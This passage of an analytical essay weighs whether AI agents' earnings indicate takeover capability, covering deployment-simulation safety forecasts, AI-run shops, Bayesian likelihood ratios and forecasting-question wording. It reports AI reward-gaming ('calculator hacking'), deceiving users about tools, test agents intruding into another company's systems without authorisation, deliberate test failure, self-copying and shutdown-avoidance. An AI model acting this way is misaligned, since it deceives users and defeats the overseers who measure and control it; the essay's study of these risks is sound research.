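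These advantages are worth little if simulated results don't carry over to real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI, though for misbehaviour in chatbots instead of earnings. Their method works as follows:

1. They take a real conversation with an older model and cut it off after one of the user's messages.
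2. They have a new, unreleased model write the next reply.
3. They repeat this across a large sample of conversations and count how often the replies misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving the user about a tool.
4. After the release, they compare these predictions with the rates in real conversations.

When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those types, the new method was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, close to chance. But for GPT-5.4, the method was more accurate than simply assuming no change in only 11 of the 20 categories.

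It also badly underestimated a form of cheating called calculator hacking, predicting that GPT-5.4 would do it 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and they note that tools that depend on changing outside information are particularly hard to reproduce.

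A shop consists almost entirely of such tools, including its stock list, its bank balance and its suppliers' replies. Simulating a business could therefore produce even larger errors. Researchers could partly solve this by replaying real moments from the shops, for example by showing a new model the customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru. This would test the model's judgement on that message, but it wouldn't show how the rest of the month would have gone, because customers and suppliers would have reacted to the new reply.

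### False positives and false negatives

Truth Terminal's $43 million wallet is a clear false positive for resource-acquisition ability, because donors sent the tokens and the bot's creator controlled them. Counting gifts separately from sales would prevent most mistakes of this kind.

When a shop loses money because its model is too obliging, the loss may understate the model's ability to make money. According to etailment, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs refers to tests in which more ruthless models made more profit. This fits that explanation, although the ruthless models may simply have been better at business. Losses may also continue because the owners have other aims. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders wanted to find out what Luna could and couldn't handle, rather than to earn retail margins. They therefore had less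 reason than an ordinary owner to rescue or close an unprofitable shop.

Sandboxed tests can also overestimate an agent's ability, as when it attacks contracts already known to be vulnerable, or underestimate it, as when the agent refuses to take part. But researchers can often read the transcripts, fix the problem and run the test again. They can't recreate the conditions of spring 2025 in Anthropic's office to see how a less generous agent would have done with the same customers.

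Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model that lost money in the office, allows a more direct comparison of the two kinds of evidence because it was also tested on RepliBench, a set of tests for self-copying. It scored 68%, the highest of the seven models listed on TakeoverBench's *Self-proliferation* page and ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 60%. Someone who saw only the shop's accounts might have thought the model harmless, despite its top score on RepliBench. That score was probably the better guide to takeover capability, because a system outside its developer's control would need to copy itself and stay running but wouldn't need to manage a shop.

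### Late records and missing records

An agent's real-world record depends on what people allow it to do. The founders of Andon Labs say that permits to sell food in San Francisco take months and that opening a café in Sweden was easier. They put their first machine inside an office because they expected vandalism in a public place. They later built Bengt for their own office because AI companies' internal rules kept them from adding things like a camera to the shop agents at those companies. Anthropic did not give its shopkeeper agent a way to pay suppliers.

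These limits are mostly sensible, but they make earnings lag behind ability. If a model became good enough tomorrow to run a restaurant, its owner would still need premises, insurance and a licence before the first sale, and by then a newer model might be available. An AI system outside its developer's control wouldn't wait for a licence, so lawful earnings are least reliable in the case where people would most want a warning.

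Sandboxed results go out of date too. TakeoverBench's RepliBench table went 13 months without an update and still listed Claude Sonnet 3.7 first, although developers had released many stronger models in that time. But this delay is much easier to fix, since an evaluator can test a new model without getting a city permit.

Publicity affects which real-world records people hear about. The founders say they choose projects partly by asking what would be fun. After simulated runs, they used to ask an AI coding assistant whether anything worth tweeting about had happened. The resulting anecdotes are not a random sample of what agents do.

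News coverage adds further selection. PYMNTS announced that "business boomed" at the Stockholm café after about two weeks of trading, but by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. Fortune (2026) described the office machine's premise as an AI running a business with no human input, although people filled the shelves and approved purchases. Barmann admitted that his reporting on Andon Market served the company's interests.

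Other records are never published. Someone whose agent earns a steady income has a reason to keep quiet, because publicity would attract competitors, and a criminal has a much stronger one. Few people also write about an agent that lost $40 uneventfully. It is therefore hard to tell whether the published cases make agents look better or worse at earning money than they typically are.

### When earning and breaking in come apart

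In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got into another company's systems without authorisation, according to an investigation METR published in August. AI-run shops were still struggling. By September, Andon Market had used up almost 40% of its original budget.

This isn't a controlled comparison, because different agents were involved, but an agent could plausibly be good at breaking into systems without being good at running a shop. An intruder can fail many times and needs to succeed only once, while a shopkeeper has to get hundreds of ordinary decisions right, and a few bad ones can wipe out the profit from the rest. The shopkeeper also depends on customers wanting what it sells.

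A shop's losses are weak evidence that the agent running it can't take resources by breaking into systems. But an agent that broke in would still have to turn its access into something it could use, and keep it after the owner noticed. Tests of breaking in and tests of running a business each leave out part of what an independent system would need.

### How far a profit should move a belief

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports one hypothesis over another. For takeover capability, it is:

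Likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the agent is capable) ÷ P(evidence if the agent is not capable)

Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that an agent is capable of a takeover, so the odds are 1 to 99. The agent then runs a profitable shop with regular help from staff. If 60% of capable agents and 40% of other agents would make a profit under those conditions, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The new odds are 1.5 to 99, and the probability rises to about 1.5%.

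Now suppose the agent makes a surplus without help. It finds its own customers, it pays for its computation and any labour, nobody rescues it from bad decisions, and an auditor confirms all of this. Fewer agents could manage this, so assume that 40% of capable agents would and 2% of others would. The likelihood ratio is 20, the odds become 20 to 99, and the probability rises to about 17%.

The probability stays low despite such a strong result because few agents are capable of a takeover. Out of 10,000 agents like this one, 100 would be capable, and 40 of those would make the surplus. Of the other 9,900, 198 would also make it. So only 40 of the 238 agents that made the surplus, or about one in six, would be capable of a takeover.

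The 2% is the false-positive rate, the share of agents without the capability that would produce the evidence anyway. The answer depends heavily on it:

| False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability after an unaided surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 29% |
| 2% | 20 | 17% |
| 5% | 8 | 7% |
| 10% | 4 | 4% |
| 20% | 2 | 2% |
| 40% | 1 | 1% |

Nobody knows how often harmless agents can support themselves, but the rate will probably rise. A simple rule-based program multiplied its money by five in the simulated business *AutoVend*, and ordinary agents are getting better at commerce. Once many harmless agents can support themselves, another agent doing so will be weak evidence about takeover risk.

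Selective reporting has a similar effect. Suppose a developer makes 50 independent attempts with the same agent and publicises only a success. With a false-positive rate of 2% per attempt, an agent that isn't capable of a takeover would still succeed at least once about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98^50). Since a capable agent would almost certainly succeed at least once, the likelihood ratio for "at least one success" is only about 1.6, barely higher than for the shop with regular help.

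An agent's failure to make an unaided surplus would be only modestly reassuring. On the original numbers, 60% of capable agents and 98% of others would fail, so a failure lowers the probability that the agent is capable from 1% to about 0.6%. If 90% of capable agents and 10% of others would pass a sandboxed test of the steps needed for self-copying, a pass would raise the probability from 1% to about 8%, less than an unaided surplus would. A failure on that test would lower it further than a failure to make a surplus, to about 0.1%, because a capable agent could usually copy itself but may have no use for a lawful business.

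The reassurance from a failed test depends on the agent trying to pass. If a fifth of capable agents failed deliberately, a failure would lower the probability that an agent is capable only to about 0.3%.

If the same agent made an unaided surplus and passed the test, multiplying the two ratios, 20 and 9, would be valid only if the two results were independent among capable agents and also among the others. The product, 180, would raise the probability to about 65%. But a harmless agent that plans well is likely to do better at both, so the true probability would be lower.

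## How to word a forecasting question about AI earnings

People who disagree about takeover risk could agree in advance on what an AI agent would have to earn, and under what conditions, to change their minds. They could write that agreement as a forecasting question. Participants estimate the probability that an event will happen by a fixed date, and whoever runs the question later "resolves" it by ruling on whether the event happened. Small differences in wording can reverse the ruling. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, prediction-market bettors now have a slang term for someone who predicted events correctly but lost the bet on a technicality.

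### What would change people's minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). The other eleven were specialists who were concerned about AI. They all spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and holding video calls. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the groups barely converged. The median sceptic's probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

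The participants also looked for cruxes, mostly questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their forecasts as much as possible. The best one for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers estimated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. The Institute points out that no single question is likely to narrow the gap much more when people disagree this strongly, because they would already disagree less if it could.

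Questions about near-term economic effects were poor cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate of the risk on learning whether American economic growth averaged more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Nor would they change it on learning whether AI systems had written five published review articles and five apps that reached the top ten in Apple's app store. Whether growth would exceed 15% in a single year before 2070 did matter to the concerned group's estimates, but hardly to the sceptics'.

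The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and gave more weight to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities or harmful power-seeking. If METR found the abilities described in the best shared question, the median sceptic's forecast would be 1%, compared with 0.10% if it didn't. But the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance by 2030.

This was a small, hand-picked group in 2023, and none of the questions focused on what a single agent could earn. Still, the answers suggest that a profitable AI shop would change few minds on either side. An agent that acquired money against its developer's wishes would be much closer to what the sceptics wanted to see.

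### How much an answer is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person should expect the answer to change their forecast. A question scores low if the event would be startling but almost certainly won't happen, or if it is likely but wouldn't change anyone's forecast.

In one of their examples, a sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe. The sceptic gives some earlier event a 20% chance, and would raise the forecast to 3.37% if it happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. The average of the two later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, should equal the forecast beforehand:

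0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% = 0.674% + 0.328% = 1.002%

The extra 0.002% comes from rounding. If the sum had been 2%, the sceptic would expect the evidence to raise the forecast on average, and so should already have raised the forecast.

Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic scale, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. A standard logarithmic measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%:

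H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The sceptic starts with an entropy of 0.0560. It would rise to 0.1474 if the event happened and fall to 0.0266 if it did not, for a weighted average of 0.0508. The answer would therefore remove about 9% of the sceptic's uncertainty on average. The best questions were about this informative, since the median sceptic's own best question was worth 9.53% as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would occur.

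The same calculation can help choose between a loose question about AI earnings and a strict one. Suppose this sceptic gives a loose question a 60% chance of a yes. A yes would raise the forecast to only 1.1%, and a no would lower it to 0.85%, so the answer would remove about 0.1% of the uncertainty. A strict question with only a 2% chance of a yes would remove about 5% if a yes raised the forecast to 10%. These forecasts are invented, but they show that a question about an unlikely event can be worth asking if a yes would change the forecast enough.

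### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI lab DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, proposed the best-known test of AI earnings. In 2023 he suggested giving an AI system $100,000 and a few months to make $1 million on a retail website. It would have to think of a product, find a manufacturer and put the product on sale, according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023). He expected an AI to pass within two years. That was evidently too optimistic, since forecasters were still debating in June 2026 whether one would pass by 2030.

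Suleyman wanted to measure whether AI could do useful work. He calls this ability "artificial capable intelligence" and distinguishes it from the superintelligence that some people fear, according to Information Age's *A new Turing Test should see if AI can make money*. His test is a poor measure of takeover capability, but he didn't design it for that purpose. Anyone who uses it that way has to deal with several gaps.

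In a forecasting question, "make $1 million" could mean sales or profit. An agent that spent $1.05 million on stock and advertising and then sold $1 million of goods would have $1 million in sales but a $50,000 loss.

Human help is a bigger problem. In the 2023 version, a person could open the bank account, sign documents and give approval at various points. The first two are formalities for a cooperative owner, but a person who approves decisions could also stop every bad one.

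When Suleyman restated the test in January 2026, he asked whether an agent could "legally" turn $100,000 into $1 million (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*). That rules out theft and counterfeit goods, which the original instruction didn't mention. But the post, as reproduced in TelecomLive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a ‘test’ for Sam Altman*, doesn't mention a retail website or set a time limit, so an agent could now pass by trading or placing lawful bets.

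### How many attempts produce a lucky winner

Betting makes the test easy to pass by luck. Suppose an agent with no skill stakes its whole $100,000 on a fair bet that pays $1 million. The average outcome of a fair bet equals the stake, so the agent has a one in ten chance of winning. With seven such agents, the chance that at least one passes is 52% (1 − 0.9^7), and with 22 it is 90%. The operator of the seven would have risked $700,000 in total, but could report only one winning agent and present its result as skill.

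Ordinary commerce also involves luck, because a mediocre product occasionally becomes a craze. If that happened in one attempt out of 100, an operator would need 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one hit. At one in 1,000, the operator would need 693. At $100,000 each, those attempts would cost $6.9 million and $69.3 million, so a large stake gives some protection against lucky winners.

Requiring an agent to start with a small stake does almost nothing to rule out luck. An agent with $100 has a 1% chance of reaching $10,000 through fair bets, so if 69 agents tried this, with $6,900 between them, there would be about an even chance that at least one would succeed.

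In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. That gain would be harder to put down to luck. Someone making fair bets would have about a one in 57,000 chance of matching it, and it would take roughly 40,000 attempts for an even chance of one such success. His company's forecasting bot also came third in a tournament against skilled humans, but was about 40th partway through the next.

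If the claim is true, the system is probably good at finding mispriced bets. But nobody has published an audit, and the $35 leaves out whatever the company spent building and running the AI. The founder also said he couldn't repeat the result on a larger scale, because his AI had already taken the easiest profits and rivals were now competing for the rest.

### Terms and forecasts on existing questions

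Several forecasting questions cover Suleyman's test or a similar one. Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* uses his 2023 instruction and gives AI until the end of 2029. By June 2026, 79 forecasters put the chance at 8%, down from an earlier 17.8% from 58 forecasters.

The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters rate AI's abilities lower. The question can resolve yes only if somebody provides $100,000, lets an agent spend it and reports what happened. A company with a capable agent might prefer to sell access to it.

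*Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, is worded more carefully. It requires net income within 12 months and makes the AI the final decision-maker. For example, the agent may hire a designer, but it must decide whether the design is good enough. The system's owners may do only what the law requires a human to do.

In Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading*, the agent starts with an internet connection and at most $100. The question excludes theft, trading, gambling and any other method where an operator could run many agents and expect a few to get lucky. These exclusions would rule out the 69 gamblers, but also the Kalshi system, whose profits may reflect real skill.

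Manifold's question *Will an AI agent run a profitable (>10% ROI) prediction market portfolio* resolves yes if an AI agent earns a return of more than 10% across at least ten markets. Play money counts and there is no minimum stake, so turning 100 units of play money into 111 across ten markets would be enough.

Two other questions concern money that an agent gets dishonestly or without authorisation. In Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, an AI has to cheat somebody out of at least $500 without being explicitly told to. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* is about developers who try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power. Its list of power-seeking behaviours includes autonomously opening or taking control of a bank account or crypto wallet. This question comes from another Forecasting Research Institute study, in which AI experts found it one of the most informative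 about catastrophic risk. Metaculus' version stood at 70% in October 2024, with only 12 forecasters.

| Event | Deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes $1 million from $100,000 (Metaculus) | End of 2029 | 8% (June 2026) |
| AI makes $1 million net from $100,000 (Manifold) | August 2026 | 15% (April 2025) |
| AI earns $10,000 from $100, without trading (Manifold) | Start of 2026 | 11% (December 2025) |
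| AI agent returns over 10% on prediction markets (Manifold) | End of 2026 | 88% (February 2026) |
| AI scams someone of $500, uninstructed (Manifold) | End of 2029 | 60% (July 2025) |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI (Manifold) | End of 2049 | 66% (May 2025) |

Few people bet on most of these questions, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The gap between 88% and 11% is still informative, because both questions are about whether an AI agent can make money and differ mainly in what counts as money and how much the agent needs. The dishonest routes also look more likely than Suleyman's test, though $500 is a far lower bar than $1 million.

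### Three wordings applied to known cases

A question about AI earnings could require that an agent "holds $1 million", that it "runs a profitable business", or that it "covers all its costs for a year without human help, as audited". Whether a real agent qualifies depends heavily on the wording.

| Case | Holds $1 million | Runs a profitable business | Covers all costs for a year, unaided and audited |
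|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal, January 2025 | Yes by quoted value, no by custody | No | No |
| Anthropic's office shop, late 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| Andon Market, September 2026 | No | No | No |
| Blogging agent's $200 week | No | Unclear | No |
| Kalshi system, if the claim is true | Yes, if the company's account counts | Yes, if trading is a business | No |

The wording "holds $1 million" gives the most misleading result. Truth Terminal meets it because strangers sent it memecoins, while the office shop doesn't, even though it sold things people wanted. Requiring the agent to control the money itself and hold it in cash would make the wording stricter, but it still wouldn't separate earnings from gifts.

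The wording "runs a profitable business" doesn't specify who does the work or which costs count. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* describes the office shop as eventually profitable, so if press reports are sufficient evidence, the question could resolve as yes on that description alone.

Under the third wording, the answer is no in every case, because people controlled Truth Terminal's wallets, staff helped the office shop, and the Kalshi system had been running for only seven months and had no published audit. The wording is also open to dispute, since "human help" could include a supplier's delivery driver, and an agent might cover its costs from a large gift.

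### Building a stronger wording

A better question can start from the third wording and close its gaps one at a time.

Only payments from unrelated customers for lawful goods or services should count as income. This excludes gifts, seed capital, stolen money and increases in the price of tokens. It also excludes trading profits, which need a separate question that requires the operator to disclose every account.

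**Costs.** The question should require the agent to pay the market price for computation, tools, premises and labour, including any work the operator's staff would otherwise do for free. Without this rule, a company could give its agent cheap computation and count the subsidy as profit.

The question should say which decisions humans may make. People may open an account or sign a lease where the law requires a human, and the agent may hire anyone it can afford. But nobody working for the operator may choose its products, correct its prices or cancel its bad deals. The operator must be able to stop an agent that is about to do harm, so it is fair to let anyone stop it at any time and count that attempt as a failure.

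A question that spans a full year covers slow seasons and gives the novelty time to wear off. The Stockholm café would have looked much better after two weeks than after seven months.

To reduce the effect of luck, the question should require the operator to register three copies of the agent before they start, and at least two of them to make a surplus. If each copy of an incapable agent has a 10% chance of a surplus and each copy of a capable agent has a 60% chance, the incapable agent would pass 2.8% of the time and the capable one about 65%. This raises the likelihood ratio from 6 with a single copy to about 23. These figures assume the copies' luck is independent, so the copies shouldn't all sell the same product in the same place.

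To verify the result, an auditor needs the agent's logs and the staff's messages as well as the bank statements, because the accounts may not show that staff rescued the agent from a bad deal.

Put together, the question might read:

> Before 1 January 2030, will an independent auditor confirm that at least two of three copies of an AI agent each made a surplus over the same 12 months? The operator must register all three publicly before they start, give each no more than $10,000, and add no capital later. Only payments from unrelated customers for lawful goods or services count as income. Each copy's income must exceed the market price of all its computation, tools, premises and labour, plus refunds and taxes. People may perform acts that the law reserves for humans, but nobody acting for the operator may make, veto or correct the agent's business decisions. A copy fails if anyone stops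 it.

None of the known cases would meet the question's criteria. One could by a 2030 deadline, but that is far from certain, so the outcome would be somewhat informative.

Several operators could still try, and the public would hear most about the winner. If ten incapable agents each have the same 2.8% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes is about 25%. The organisers should therefore publish every registered attempt, so that readers can tell whether a success was the only attempt or one of ten.

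A "no" result would also be ambiguous if nobody tried. The organisers could cancel the question if fewer than five operators registered, and add a second question about whether at least five will register. Forecasters could then give separate estimates of what agents can do and what companies will let them do.

The wording sets no minimum surplus, so an agent that finished the year one dollar ahead would pass. The organisers could ask the question separately for minimum surpluses of $1,000, $100,000 and $1 million. The blogging agent's hypothetical $32 a week would meet only the lowest. An agent that started with $10,000 and met all three would have shown that it could put growing sums to use.

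Even the strictest version covers only lawful business by an agent with a cooperative owner. Unauthorised ways of getting money need their own questions.
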